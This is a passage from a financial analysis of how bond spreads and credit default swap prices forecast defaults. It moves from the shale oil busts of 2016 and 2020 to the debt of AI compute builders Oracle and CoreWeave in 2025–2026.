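Some of the excess had little to do with oil companies. BIS's *Tensions in high-yield bond markets* (2016) describes how investors withdrew money from junk bond funds in late 2015, forcing the funds to sell illiquid bonds. One of them, the Third Avenue Focused Credit Fund, suspended redemptions. The wide spreads also caused a false alarm about the economy. In Hart Energy's *US high-yield energy bonds risk premiums reach widest point* (2016), the strategist Martin Fridson put the chance of a US recession within a year at 44%,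 but none came.

In February 2016, 73% of junk oil and gas bonds had spreads above 1,000 bp, the usual threshold for distress, according to S&P Global's *Distressed bond numbers fall but defaults accelerate* (2016). Only about 22% of energy debt defaulted over two years, so most of those bonds survived. Most bonds just above the threshold should survive even if investors price the risk correctly, because a spread of 1,000 bp implies only a 28% chance of default within two years.

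### Why creditors recovered so little

Moody's studied 15 producers that went bankrupt in 2015. Their creditors recovered 21% on average, compared with about 59% in earlier decades, according to Energy Voice's *Oil bankruptcies leave lenders catastrophic recovery rate* (2016). Junk bonds recovered 6%, compared with 30% previously and about 16% for the fibre builders' bonds.

Low oil prices bankrupted producers and also reduced what buyers would pay for the reserves that served as collateral. Banks had first claim on whatever was left. A lender who treats the chance of default and the recovery rate as independent will underestimate losses on any borrower whose collateral loses value under the same conditions that cause the default.

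In June 2014, investors had not priced in recoveries as low as 6%. By the spring of 2016, prices largely reflected such losses. Oil & Gas 360 (2016) reported that bids on $77 billion of energy bonds were below 50 cents on the dollar. Two bonds of Ultra Petroleum, a gas producer, traded at about 15 cents around the time it filed for bankruptcy, though creditors who wait sometimes recover much more than the trading price, as Mirant's did. On the loss test, prices were badly wrong before the bust and roughly right in the middle of it, too late to be much use to investors who already owned the bonds.

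Many producers tried to avoid bankruptcy by persuading bondholders to swap their bonds for claims that were smaller or due later. Moody's found that fewer than half of the producers that made such swaps in 2015 avoided bankruptcy. Halcon Resources and SandRidge Energy both made swaps and still filed for bankruptcy in 2016.

### The second trial, in 2020

By late 2019, investors were wary again. Junk energy bonds paid 424 basis points (bp) more than other junk bonds on November 22, the widest gap since April 2016, according to Dallas Fed's *Snapshot* (2019). By February 25, 2020, their spread over Treasuries was 851 bp, according to Hart Energy's *US junk energy index spread widens three year high*. In early March, Saudi Arabia and Russia started a price war, just before lockdowns cut demand for fuel.

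In late March 2020, the gap between spreads on energy junk bonds and other junk bonds reached 1,416 bp, according to the Dallas Fed's *Energy Indicators* (2020). The spread for the whole junk market was then about 990 bp, so the energy spread was probably about 2,300 bp.

| Date | Spread | Implied, 40% recovery (1 yr / 2 yrs) | Implied, 6% recovery (1 yr / 2 yrs) | Actual (1 yr / 2 yrs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
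| February 25, 2020 | 851 bp | 13% / 25% | 9% / 17% | about 14% / under 20% |
| Late March 2020 | about 2,300 bp | 32% / 54% | 22% / 39% | about 14% / under 20% |

The February spread was remarkably close, partly by luck, since nobody buying bonds that week knew about the price war. The March spread was too high by a factor of about 1.5 to 3. The two-year figure assumes that no more than 6% defaulted in 2021, which was Fitch's forecast that January. The true rate may well be lower, because the 20 producers that filed for bankruptcy in 2021 owed only $2.1 billion in total (Haynes Boone, 2022), compared with $51 billion for the 36 that filed in the first eight months of 2020 (Reuters, 2020).

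Central banks are a large part of the reason. They offered huge sums to keep credit flowing, and the Federal Reserve started buying corporate bonds in June. Kraemer (2021) reports in *2020 Annual Global Corporate Default And Rating Transition Study* that the spread on American junk debt fell from 991 bp on March 23 to 434 bp at the end of the year. Without the rescue, the March prices might have been about right. Lenders therefore also have to forecast whether a rescue will come, which has little to do with any producer's wells.

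Spreads were a much better guide to which companies would fail. *High Yield Indices* (Galdi and Peacock, 2020) lists the ten junk issuers whose bonds lost most in March 2020. Three had already filed for bankruptcy or restructured their debts. The other seven included five oil and gas companies (Whiting Petroleum, Unit, California Resources, Bruin and Summit Midstream) and the retailer Party City. All six had defaulted by the end of July, according to Kraemer's list of defaults.

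Their bonds already had unusually wide spreads before the price war. Subtracting March's change from the end-of-March figures gives spreads of about 4,850 bp for Whiting and 3,180 bp for Bruin at the end of February, when the average junk bond had a spread of 524 bp. All six had spreads of at least about 1,100 bp. Whiting still had an average rating of B1 at the end of March, and it filed for bankruptcy on April 1.

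Choosing companies from a list of the worst performers makes the market's forecasts look more accurate than they were, because it leaves out bonds that looked likely to default but survived. In spring 2020, 51 energy bonds in an index of investment-grade debt had spreads above 1,000 bp, according to S&P Global's *Distressed in distressing times* (2020). Kraemer found that no company anywhere that began 2020 with an investment-grade rating from S&P defaulted that year. Ratings, unlike spreads, separated those borrowers from the companies that did default. Bond prices still ranked shale companies by risk better than they had ranked power companies in 2002, when the order was nearly backwards.

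Losses reached creditors with more senior claims than in 2016. Secured debt made up 46% of what bankrupt producers owed, compared with 35% in 2016, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Accelerated bankruptcies*. Hart Energy (2020) reported that a speaker at an industry webinar said banks were taking material losses "across the board" on loans secured by oil and gas reserves, unlike in 2016 and 2017.

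### Forecast or echo?

A bond price that only follows the oil price can still forecast defaults fairly well, because producers default when oil is cheap. But it adds no information for anyone who already watches the oil price.

Much of the movement in energy bond spreads from 2014 to 2016 seems to have simply followed the price of oil. When oil recovered in the spring of 2016, energy bonds did too. S&P Global found that by early June their spread was half its recent record high, and the gap between energy and other junk bonds was the narrowest in 18 months. Investors also seemed to pay more attention to oil prices than to defaults. The share of oil and gas bonds with spreads above 1,000 bp fell from 73% in February 2016 to 42% in mid-April, even as defaults accelerated.

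The autumn of 2019 is the best evidence that bond investors sometimes knew more than the oil price showed. Oil cost between $50 and $60, about the same as in late 2016 or a little more, but the extra spread on energy bonds was 424 bp, compared with as little as 45 bp in 2016. The oil price cannot explain a ninefold difference, even allowing for different indices. Producers had kept failing, with 33 bankruptcies in the first three quarters of 2019. The Dallas Fed also mentions waning investor interest in energy, so some of the 424 bp may have reflected that rather than a forecast of default. Either way, the larger extra spread was a correct sign that the industry was fragile before the shock arrived.

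The oil price alone cannot explain the ranking of individual companies by spread either. Every producer faced much the same price, so Whiting's spread could reach nine times the average only because investors saw something about Whiting, such as its debts or its costs.

Separating the two is harder still because debt may have moved the oil price. The BIS found that after June 2014 producers sold more oil in the futures market as the price fell, although one might expect them to hold back. Indebted companies that needed to protect their income may have pushed the price down further by selling. The BIS calls its evidence tentative. If the BIS is right, the oil price already contained some information about the producers' distress.

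### The oil price of computing

The hourly rent for an AI chip is a compute builder's closest equivalent to the oil price. It determines what the builder earns on capacity it has not sold under contract, and what its chips would fetch if lenders seized them. If rents fell sharply, builders would default more often and their creditors would recover less, as happened with shale when oil prices fell.

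Chips are worse collateral than oil in one respect. A producer can leave oil in the ground and wait for a better price, but a chip loses value as newer ones arrive, whether or not anyone rents it. Once a builder has paid for its chips, it will usually rent them out at any price that covers electricity and upkeep. Indebted builders could therefore keep adding to a glut, much as indebted producers kept pumping oil.

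Long contracts delay the damage from falling rents for computing power as long as the customer can pay, much as hedges delayed the damage from falling oil prices for some shale producers. The price of oil was public in 2014, but much computing power is sold under private agreements, so a fall in rents could show up in builders' bond prices before outsiders hear of it. That may make builders' bonds more informative than shale bonds were. An investor would learn about a particular builder, though, only if its spread widened while rents and the spreads of similar builders stayed the same.

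## Oracle: default insurance bought to hedge loans

The telecoms, power and shale busts are over, but nobody knows yet how the AI borrowers will fare. Among them, investors most closely watch the debt of Oracle, a database company that now also rents out computing power, much of it to OpenAI. On December 4, 2026, insuring Oracle's debt for five years cost a record 384.87 basis points a year, roughly eight times the price in mid-2025. Some investors read the increase as a warning of default. Others attribute much of it to banks that bought the insurance so they could keep lending.

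### From 50 to 385 basis points

Oracle's five-year CDS cost less than 50 bp in mid-2025, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Is There Really Carnage in Hyperscaler Credit?* (2026), and had reached 80 bp by mid-November, according to Axios' *Investors sour on Big Tech debt amid AI arms race* (2025). On December 11, after Oracle's results fell short of forecasts, it was at 139 bp, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence data that Cooper reported for Reuters. ICE, another provider, had it at about 141 bp that day, according to AllMind's *Oracle’s Credit Risk Hits Highest Since 2009 on Earnings*. The difference between the two providers was small compared with the rise that followed.

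The old record of 198 bp dated from the 2008 financial crisis. The price matched it on July 17, 2026 and reached 203 bp on July 20, according to ICE figures in 东方财富网's *AI信贷市场已现“恐慌迹象”？* (2026), a Chinese market report. It was 261 bp on October 8 (杨, *甲骨文CDS利差创历史新高*), 288 bp a week later (KSL, *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles*) and 356 bp on November 25 (东方财富网, *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换（CDS）上涨17个基点至356个基点的历史高位*, 2026). The December 4 figure comes from Markit, and BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide* summarises the Reuters report on it.

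The table lists these prices alongside Oracle's bonds. The third column gives the five-year default probability implied by each CDS price, calculated in the usual way and assuming 40% recovery.

| Date | Five-year CDS | Implied five-year default probability | Oracle's bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-November 2025 | 80 bp | 6% | A 30-year bond at 65 cents, down 8% since October |
| December 11, 2025 | 139 bp | 11% | 2055 bond at 196 bp over Treasuries |
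| Early August 2026 | about 200 bp | 15% | February 2031 bond yielding 6.23% |
| October 8, 2026 | 261 bp | 20% | 2056 bond at 82 cents, yielding over 8.3% |
| October 14, 2026 | 288 bp | 21% | |
| November 25, 2026 | 356 bp | 26% | |
| December 4, 2026 | 385 bp | 27% | 2031 bonds yielding 8.47% |

Part of the rise in bond yields came from a rise in Treasury yields, not from anything specific to Oracle. The ten-year Treasury yield reached 5.33% around the start of October, its highest since 2002.

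### What Oracle owes

Oracle's operations brought in $32.0 billion of cash in the fiscal year that ended in May 2026, but the company reported free cash flow of minus $23.7 billion after capital spending. Cape Fear Advisors' *Oracle, Adding It Up* cites a table in Oracle's filing that puts the shortfall at 139% of net income, up from 3% the year before.

Oracle reported that operating cash flow jumped to $23 billion in the following quarter, but free cash flow was still about minus $5 billion. Customers' advance payments may explain part of the jump. Oracle had said earlier in the year that customers on most of its new large AI contracts would either pay upfront for the chips or supply their own.

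Oracle had $125.3 billion of debt by December 2026, according to 中财网's *Oracle AI烧钱债务危机警报 CDS飙至历史高位* (2026). It had also signed $288 billion of data-centre leases that had not started. Management did not expect free cash flow to turn positive until the second half of fiscal 2028, which begins in December 2027.

Oracle is still a much stronger company than the fibre builders were. It made $17.0 billion of net income in fiscal 2026, and customers have signed contracts worth more than $600 billion in future revenue. But it can collect that revenue only if the data centres open and the customers can pay.

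S&P cut Oracle's rating from BBB to BBB- in July 2026, leaving it one step above junk. WEC, a Wisconsin utility group due to supply one of Oracle's sites, said the downgrade had triggered a demand for more collateral, according to a Morgan Stanley report that 杨 describes. Similar collateral clauses helped push the power producer NRG into default in 2002, but Oracle has far more cash coming in than NRG did. WEC also said that the current rating already required full collateral, so another downgrade should not increase the amount Oracle must post to it.

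### What the price implies about default

At 40% recovery, a 385 bp spread implies a default rate of 0.0385 / 0.6 = 6.4% a year, or about 27% over five years. A year earlier, IFR's *Taking a position* (2025) gave 10% for Oracle.

The 27% can't be read directly as a forecast, because part of the premium compensates sellers for bearing risk and part may come from hedging demand. The figure also depends on a guess about how much creditors would recover. If they recovered only 16%, as the fibre builders' bondholders did, the same price would imply a default probability of about 20%. If Oracle's profitable software business raised recovery to 60%, the price would imply 38%.

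The formula also spreads the risk of default evenly over five years, but Oracle's risk seems to be concentrated in 2028. Its site in Port Washington, Wisconsin, needs a new transmission line, and in August 2026 the state regulator restarted the application process. Oracle had told investors to expect the first capacity there in the second half of 2027, but Morgan Stanley sees a real risk that the site will not get meaningful power until mid-2028. A second site, in New Mexico, is waiting for a rerouted gas pipeline.

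Analysts disagree about how such delays affect Oracle's credit. Barclays called the New Mexico delay neutral, because Oracle can put off buying chips for a building that has no power. Morgan Stanley objects that the delay also postpones revenue and that Oracle must still buy the chips later. If several buildings get power at about the same time in 2028, Oracle will have to equip them all within a few quarters while it starts paying rent on them. A $9.4 billion construction loan on the Abilene campus in Texas also falls due that year, and investors will price the replacement bonds according to Oracle's credit. Morgan Stanley's objection is stronger from a lender's point of view, because companies tend to fail when they cannot refinance, and this schedule would put the spending and the refinancing in the same year.

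Investors can buy protection on Oracle without expecting it to default. Altana Wealth, a London hedge fund, bought protection at about 50 bp in October 2025. "We don't see Oracle defaulting anytime soon," one of its managers told CeFPro Connect, but he thought the price was far too low. Someone who bought $10 million of protection at that price could have sold it for more than $1 million in December 2026, while Oracle was still paying its debts on time.

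In the spring and early summer of 2002, protection on Ericsson, Alcatel and El Paso cost about this much, between 340 and 390 bp, and all three survived. Protection on WorldCom cost about 350 bp that March, and the company was bankrupt four months later. One failure in four is close to 27%, but four cases from one crisis cannot confirm that figure.

### How lending creates demand for insurance

The case for discounting Oracle's CDS price starts with loans for data centres that Oracle does not own. In the autumn of 2025, about 20 banks arranged an $18 billion loan for a campus in New Mexico, and others were assembling $38 billion for sites that the developer Vantage was building in Texas and Wisconsin. Jacobs reports in *Oracle's credit risk is spiking* that Oracle was to be the tenant at all of them. By October 2026, Morgan Stanley put the construction debt linked to Oracle at about $79 billion.

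A bank that arranges such a loan normally plans to sell most of it to other investors. Until then, its repayment depends on Oracle's rent. The bank cannot buy insurance on a newly created project vehicle, so it buys CDS on Oracle, the tenant. This is the closest hedge available, but it is imperfect because a site without electricity can hurt the lender even while Oracle keeps paying its own debts. Banks are also holding the loans for longer because deals have become so large. A Bank of America executive told Treasury & Risk that selling the loans, which used to take about three months, could take nine to twelve, and that banks would probably hedge in the meantime.

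Banks have a second reason to buy protection, which is that their exposure to any one borrower is limited. Suppose a bank's limit for Oracle is $5 billion and it has already lent $4.8 billion. If it buys $1 billion of protection, its exposure falls to $3.8 billion, and it can lend another $1.2 billion. The protection costs $38.5 million a year at the December price, which the bank may accept if the extra business earns more.

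Many of these purchases come from banks' credit valuation adjustment (CVA) desks, which manage the risk that a customer will default on a derivative, according to The Star's *Hyperscaler debt flood fuels derivatives bonanza* (2026). When a technology company sells bonds in euros but wants dollars, for example, it often signs a currency swap with a bank. If the exchange rate moves so that the company owes the bank $200 million, the bank would lose that money if the company defaulted. The CVA desk buys CDS to cover that loss. The more the company borrows abroad, the more protection the desk needs, even if the company's finances have not changed.

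The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky took this argument furthest in Axios' *How to monitor tech debt that could fuel an AI bubble* (2025). In his view, investors were hedging their Oracle debt so that they could buy more of it, and heavy trading in CDS was a sign that they were not nervous. Orders for Oracle's latest bond sale were five times the amount on offer, which is consistent with his view.

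Kedrosky's explanation is plausible for 2025, but less so as the price of cover rises. In February 2026, when Oracle's CDS cost about 160 bp, the bank in the example would have paid $16 million a year for its $1 billion of cover. By December the same cover cost more than twice as much, which made it harder to justify a hedge bought only to make room for new business. Banks that were still buying had probably either failed to sell their loans or become more worried about Oracle.

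### A new and thin market

Trading in Oracle's CDS totaled about $9.2 billion in the ten weeks to December 5, 2025, up from $410 million in the same period a year earlier, according to Barclays figures in Treasury & Risk (2025). Outstanding contracts had doubled in three months to $14.1 billion, including trades that cancel each other out. Even if banks had bought all of them to hedge construction loans, they would have covered less than a fifth of the $79 billion of those loans that Morgan Stanley later counted, so demand from lenders could continue for a long time.

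There was hardly a market in other hyperscalers' CDS before the borrowing began. IFR reports that a market in Meta's CDS appeared within hours of the company's plan to sell $30 billion of bonds in October 2025. Only one dealer quoted prices for Alphabet's CDS in July 2025, but six did by the end of the year. Bank of America's monthly trading in hyperscaler CDS grew tenfold between the start of 2025 and May 2026. In October 2026, Goldman Sachs reported that trading in the CDS of individual AI companies had risen 400% in a year, and that Oracle's were the most traded. Arias-Barrera's *Concentration Risk by Architecture* notes that JPMorgan sells a standard basket of protection on all five hyperscalers in units of $25 million.

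Heavy trading raises the price of protection when buyers are in more of a hurry than sellers, but not by itself, since every buyer needs a seller. A few large trades can be enough to raise it. ESRB's *Credit default swaps* (2025), a study by Europe's financial stability board, found that few trades set the prices of individual companies' CDS, and that those trades are concentrated among a small number of firms.

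Meta is the clearest example of default protection that looks too expensive for the company's credit. In May 2026, protection on Meta cost 73 bp, compared with about 52 bp for an index of North American investment-grade companies, even though S&P rated Meta AA-, four notches above the index's average of about BBB+. Andrew Weinberg of the hedge fund Saba Capital called selling such protection "the best opportunity in AA credit default swaps" in a very long time. He described many buyers as captive, meaning that a bank's lending or CVA desk has to buy at any price.

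Weinberg's argument applies much better to Meta than to Oracle, because it concerns companies with top ratings and little debt, and Oracle has neither. Meta's price can still give a rough idea of how much hedging might add to Oracle's. Suppose hedging demand accounted for all 73 bp of Meta's price, which is surely too much, and added twice as much to Oracle's because of its construction loans. Subtracting 146 bp from 385 leaves 239 bp, which still implies an 18% chance of default within five years. Hedging would have to add far more to Oracle's price than to Meta's to account for most of the 385 bp.

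### Bonds, shares and the rating

Banks that hedge their loans with CDS have no reason to sell Oracle's shares, but investors sold the shares too. After the disappointing results in December 2025, the CDS price rose about 17 bp during the day, the spread on the 2055 bond widened 19 bp, and the shares fell 10%. By December 2026, the shares had fallen 47% since the start of the year.

The biggest jumps in the CDS price also came with bad news. Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026) reports that the price rose to 212 bp in July 2026 as traders worried that cheap Chinese AI models would make renting out computing power less profitable. It rose 26 bp in one night in October, when investors were also selling other data-centre companies' debt, and 21 bp on December 4, after a report that OpenAI had missed a revenue goal. Banks negotiate loans over months, so they are unlikely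 to have repeatedly reached their lending limits on the days when bad news came out.

However, a bank that has left part of a loan unhedged may rush to buy protection when it hears bad news. WorldCom's banks did this in March 2002, and the company later defaulted. Such a purchase is a hedge, but it also reflects the bank's judgement that the borrower has become riskier, so the price may contain information about default even when the buyers are hedging.

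S&P cut Oracle's rating to BBB- in July. BondbloX reported that shortly before the downgrade, Oracle's CDS was already at record highs while S&P still rated the company BBB. The downgrade shows that analysts who read the accounts also thought Oracle had become weaker, but it supports only a small part of the CDS price, because BBB- is still investment grade. Advisor Perspectives found in early August that Oracle's bonds already yielded about as much as bonds rated BB, which is junk, and the CDS price has almost doubled since then.

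Banks hedge their exposure to all five hyperscalers, but the bond spreads of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, unlike Oracle's, had stayed fairly flat since the start of 2025, at or below the average for AA-rated companies. Arias-Barrera accepts that lending limits drive much of the buying, but thinks that hyperscalers' CDS prices also contain information that ratings miss, such as the difficulty of finishing such large projects and the commitments that companies keep off their balance sheets. Oracle has $288 billion of these commitments in leases that have not yet started.

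In December 2025, when Oracle's CDS spread was about 140 bp, Kedrosky thought that simple hedging could explain CDS prices, but that a rise well beyond those levels would be the real sign of stress. Oracle's spread is now 2.7 times as wide.

### The gap between CDS and bond spreads

The basis is the CDS spread minus the bond spread. If banks are bidding up the price of protection to hedge loans, the basis should be positive. If investors have become more worried about default, the two spreads should widen together and the basis should stay near zero.

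S&P Global's *Not All Investment‑Grade Tech Credit Trades the Same* (2026), published in April, shows Oracle's basis ranging from −50 to +18 bp. CDS protection was therefore sometimes much cheaper than bond spreads implied and never much more expensive. The gap varied about twice as much as Meta's and closed repeatedly. This pattern fits bursts of hedging or bond sales that temporarily distort one of the two prices. A lasting premium for protection would have kept the basis clearly above zero.

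In early August the CDS cost about 200 bp, and the February 2031 bond paid about 180 bp over Treasuries, for a basis of +20 bp. Subtracting the basis from the CDS spread would lower the implied five-year default probability only from 15% to 14%.

The December figures allow a rougher comparison. The 2031 bonds yielded 8.47% on December 4. If the matching Treasury yielded the same as in August, about 4.4%, their spread was 404 bp, wider than the CDS spread. If it yielded 5.33%, the ten-year Treasury's October high, their spread was 314 bp and the basis was about +70 bp. The bond spread had thus widened by between 134 and 224 bp since August, compared with 185 bp for the CDS. Most of the rise in the CDS spread also appeared in the bond spread, and the bonds alone implied a five-year default probability of 23–29%.

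A small basis is imperfect evidence, because traders profit from closing the gap. When the CDS spread is 385 bp and the bond spread is 330 bp, a trader can sell protection, borrow the bond and sell it, and earn about 55 bp a year minus the cost of borrowing the bond. These trades push down both the CDS price and the bond price, so enough hedging in the CDS market could widen the bond spread as well. Bond prices can also fall simply because a company sells too many bonds. That may be why Meta's basis has ranged from 0 to −37 bp despite all the hedging of its debt.

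New bond sales can explain only part of the rise in Oracle's CDS spread, because the company has said it would limit them. In February 2026 it said it would raise up to $50 billion in debt and equity and expected to sell no further bonds that calendar year. Fortune (2026) quoted Bank of America analysts who thought this removed some of the worry about supply. Oracle raised $30 billion within days, and its CDS spread has more than doubled since then. However, investors may already be preparing for new bonds in 2027, because the company plans to raise about $40 billion in debt and equity in the fiscal year to May.

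Before late November 2025, Morgan Stanley's analysts had recommended buying Oracle's bonds together with CDS protection, a bet that the CDS spread would widen more than the bond spread. As evidence came in, they dropped the bonds and by late November recommended only the protection. Investors who followed the new advice gained when the CDS spread later widened and avoided the fall in the bonds.

### If banks sell the loans

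Hedging by construction lenders should be temporary. Morgan Stanley expected some of it to unwind once banks had sold their loans to other investors. A bank that sells a $500 million piece of a loan no longer needs the protection it bought on that piece. It can sell the protection too, which should lower its price.

Banks arranged the first large loans in the autumn of 2025. Even on the slow schedule of nine to twelve months, they should have sold many of them by the autumn of 2026, when the CDS price was rising faster than ever. This is evidence against temporary hedging as the explanation for the price, but it is not decisive. The buyers of the loans may have hedged too, as Morgan Stanley warned, and banks have not published how much they have sold. Investors also may not want the roughly $33 billion of construction debt tied to the two delayed sites in Wisconsin and New Mexico. If a bank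 cannot sell a loan because the building has no power, it will keep its hedge, and the lack of power will have caused both the hedging and the credit problem.

The clearest fall in the price of Oracle's CDS came after the company announced its funding plan in February 2026. The CDS became 17% cheaper, according to Rallies' *Oracle’s $45–50B Debt and Equity Plan Sends CDS 17% Lower*, although Oracle's shares fell. The two reactions are consistent because selling new shares makes a company's debt safer at its shareholders' expense. Loan sales did not cause the fall, since the banks had as many construction loans to hedge after the announcement as before it. Within weeks the price was back at about 160 bp, higher than it had been in December.

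## CoreWeave: from easy borrowing to distressed prices in months

CoreWeave does little except rent out AI chips, most of them bought with borrowed money. Unlike Oracle, it has no profitable software business to fall back on if its data centres disappoint. In 2026 investors lost confidence in its debt unusually fast. Five-year insurance on that debt cost about 547 bp a year at the end of June and as much as 1,534 bp on November 25.

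### Renting out borrowed chips

CoreWeave is a "neocloud", a cloud company that specialises in computing power for AI. It runs about 52 data centres, and its customers include Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 中财网's *AI需求韧性凸显 CoreWeave三季报超预期债务忧虑缓和* (2026). Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $3.66 billion, up from $1.37 billion a year earlier.

This kind of growth uses up cash because CoreWeave borrows to buy chips after a customer signs a contract for computing power, and the customer's payments repay the loan gradually. CoreWeave therefore has to borrow more as it signs more contracts. It planned $37–39 billion of capital spending in 2026, almost three times the revenue it expected for the year, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). Its free cash flow in the first half was minus $10.5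 billion, according to 虎嗅网's *CoreWeave债券收益率逼近15%引发AI算力股大跌，融资扩张模式承压* (2026).

Interest takes almost a quarter of CoreWeave's revenue. In the third quarter, the company had $846 million of net interest expense and lost $709 million, so without the interest it would have made about $137 million, ignoring tax. That figure is after depreciation, the chips' loss in value, which uses no cash, so CoreWeave has more money available for interest than $137 million suggests. But the loss in value is real, and CoreWeave will have to repay the loans it used to buy the chips.

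Reports differ on how much CoreWeave owes. Its accounts show $35.6 billion of debt on June 30, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026), while KSL, using LSEG data, gave a figure of nearly $50 billion in mid-October. Most of the gap probably comes from different definitions of debt rather than new borrowing over the summer, because 中财网 gives a total of more than $50 billion for June. CoreWeave's total liabilities, which include leases and customers' advance payments, were $72 billion on June 30. The figures of about $50 billion most likely add the leases to the $35.6 billion.

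The smaller total, $35.6 billion, is the right one for judging interest costs. Net interest was $640 million in the second quarter, or about 7% a year on that debt. The larger total better reflects how much CoreWeave has promised to pay, because the company owes rent on its data centres whether or not it has customers for them. The smaller total had grown by 64% in six months, from $21.6 billion at the end of 2025.

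### Who gets paid first

Of the $35.6 billion, $13.6 billion was in delayed-draw term loans, in which lenders commit to a maximum amount and CoreWeave draws the money as it buys chips. Another $5.1 billion was equipment finance. Nearly all the rest, $16.6 billion, was in convertible bonds, which holders can exchange for shares, and senior notes.

CoreWeave secures the term loans with chips and customer contracts, which it can place in a subsidiary created for the purpose. For a $2.6 billion loan in July 2025, for example, it pledged substantially all the assets of a subsidiary called CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VII. If the borrower fails to pay, the lenders can take those assets.

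Lenders came to accept lower interest on these loans. The July 2025 loan had an interest rate 4 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark overnight rate. In early 2026, CoreWeave arranged an $8.5 billion loan with an investment-grade rating, part of it at only 2.25 points above SOFR. That loan is non-recourse, meaning lenders can claim the assets behind it but not CoreWeave's other assets, so a default on it would not necessarily be a credit event for CoreWeave itself.

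Holders of the unsecured notes have no chips or contracts to seize, and get only what is left after the secured lenders are paid. The table shows how much each group would have recovered if CoreWeave had failed on June 30, depending on what its assets fetched. It treats the term loans and equipment finance as one pool of $18.7 billion of secured debt.

| Value of assets | Secured lenders recover | Unsecured noteholders recover |
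|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | 100% | 68% |
| $25 billion | 100% | 38% |
| $20 billion | 100% | 8% |

If the assets fetched $20 billion instead of $30 billion, the secured lenders would still be repaid in full, but the noteholders would lose nearly everything. The noteholders would probably recover less than the table shows, because landlords, suppliers and customers who had paid in advance would also have claims. Calpine's bankruptcy divided its creditors in much the same way.

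The two kinds of debt can have very different prices at the same time. *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that in late November banks were preparing a multibillion-dollar loan to CoreWeave, backed by its contract with Meta. The rate was less than half the yield on CoreWeave's unsecured notes in October. The lenders mainly have to judge whether Meta will pay. Noteholders may benefit if the loan pays for profitable chips, but the banks have first claim on the money from the Meta contract.

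### From 547 to 1,534 basis points

Investors were eager to lend to CoreWeave in the spring of 2026. In April it sold $1.75 billion of 9.75% unsecured notes due in 2031, after enlarging the sale by $500 million. It sold another $1 billion of the same notes a week later, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.75 Billion Notes Offerings* (2026). Over the second quarter, CoreWeave raised more than $10 billion from unsecured debt and convertible bonds.

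*CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (Stan, 2026) reported on June 11 that Applied Digital, a data-centre developer, had sold $1.59 billion of junk bonds for a CoreWeave site in North Dakota. The bonds yielded 7%, down from the 10% investors demanded for the same project in November 2025.

Despite the headline, that 7% was Applied Digital's borrowing cost. CoreWeave also sold unsecured notes in June, due in 2032, at 9.625%. Lenders to a landlord usually take less risk than lenders to its tenant, because the landlord can look for a new tenant, and a bankrupt tenant that wants to stay has to keep paying rent. The 7% yield was therefore a poor measure of CoreWeave's risk, but the drop from 10% shows how much more relaxed lenders had become.

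The table shows CoreWeave's debt from that point on. The two probability columns give the default probabilities implied by the CDS price, calculated in the usual way, assuming 40% recovery in the first column and 20% in the second.

| Date in 2026 | Five-year CDS | Implied five-year default probability, 40% recovery | Same, 20% recovery | Unsecured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of June | 547 bp | 37% | 29% | 2032 notes sold that month at about 9.6% |
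| October 12 | 881 bp | 52% | 42% | |
| October 14 | just over 1,000 bp | 57% | 46% | 2031 notes at 81 cents, 2032 notes at 77 |
| October 15 | nearly 1,100 bp | 60% | 50% | |
| November 25 | up to 1,534 bp | 72% | 62% | |

The first two CDS prices come from MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026). The last, from ICE, was an intraday high after a record rise of 209 bp, according to 东方财富网. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yield Briefly Tops 16% as Earnings Week Begins* (2026) reports that the 2031 notes yielded more than 15% on October 14 and briefly more than 16% that week.

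Some of the CDS buyers were hedging, as with Oracle. *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* (DiMauro, 2026) describes growing demand for protection against AI borrowers in mid-October. But the notes also fell in price. They yielded just over 15% when ten-year Treasuries yielded about 5.2%, a spread of roughly 1,000 bp, which was about the same as the CDS spread. So there is little sign that hedging had pushed the CDS price far above what noteholders were demanding.

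### What changed after June?

The 2032 notes lost almost a quarter of their value between June and mid-October. It is hard to find news from those months that seems big enough to justify that drop.

The Federal Reserve raised its benchmark rate in September for the first time since 2023, and on October 14 a high inflation figure pushed up Treasury yields. If medium-term Treasuries yielded about 4.4% in June, as they did in August, the rise in their yields directly accounts for less than one percentage point of the increase of more than five points in CoreWeave's yields. The indirect effect was probably larger, because higher interest rates hurt a company like CoreWeave more than most.

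Other AI companies were also having trouble. *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) mentions a six-day fall in chip makers' shares and several delayed stock market listings, including that of the Australian data-centre operator Firmus. It describes the immediate cause of the October 14 selling as "tough to pinpoint". CoreWeave's shares fell 15.5% that day.

CoreWeave lost $626 million in the second quarter, and its quarterly interest bill had climbed from $388 million to $640 million. Still, investors who bought its notes in April and June knew they were adding to its debt. Revenue was up 112%, so there was no sign that demand had weakened.

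In November 2025, some analysts already feared that CoreWeave's commitments would overwhelm it (Fortune, 2025). The company then had $9.7 billion of bills due within a year.

It would be wrong to conclude from the price change alone that investors were careless in June. They were already charging enough for a 37% chance of default, and a good forecaster's estimate can rise from 37% to 72% quite often. Imagine 100 companies that each have a 37% chance of default. If the forecaster is well calibrated, 72% of the companies whose estimates reach 72% will default. Only 37 companies default in total, so up to 51 of the 100 could reach that level at some point. Roughly half of such companies could therefore go through what CoreWeave did without the forecaster having made any mistake. (This ignores risk premiums, which probably rose as well.)

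The months before June give better evidence that lenders made a mistake. They cut the yield on the North Dakota project by three percentage points while CoreWeave's debt was growing by more than half. Krishnamurthy and Muir found the same combination of cheaper credit and fast-growing debt before banking crises. CoreWeave's sales had grown too, but it is hard to see why a company borrowing so quickly would have become so much safer. Lenders probably charged too little in June, though nobody can yet say by how much.

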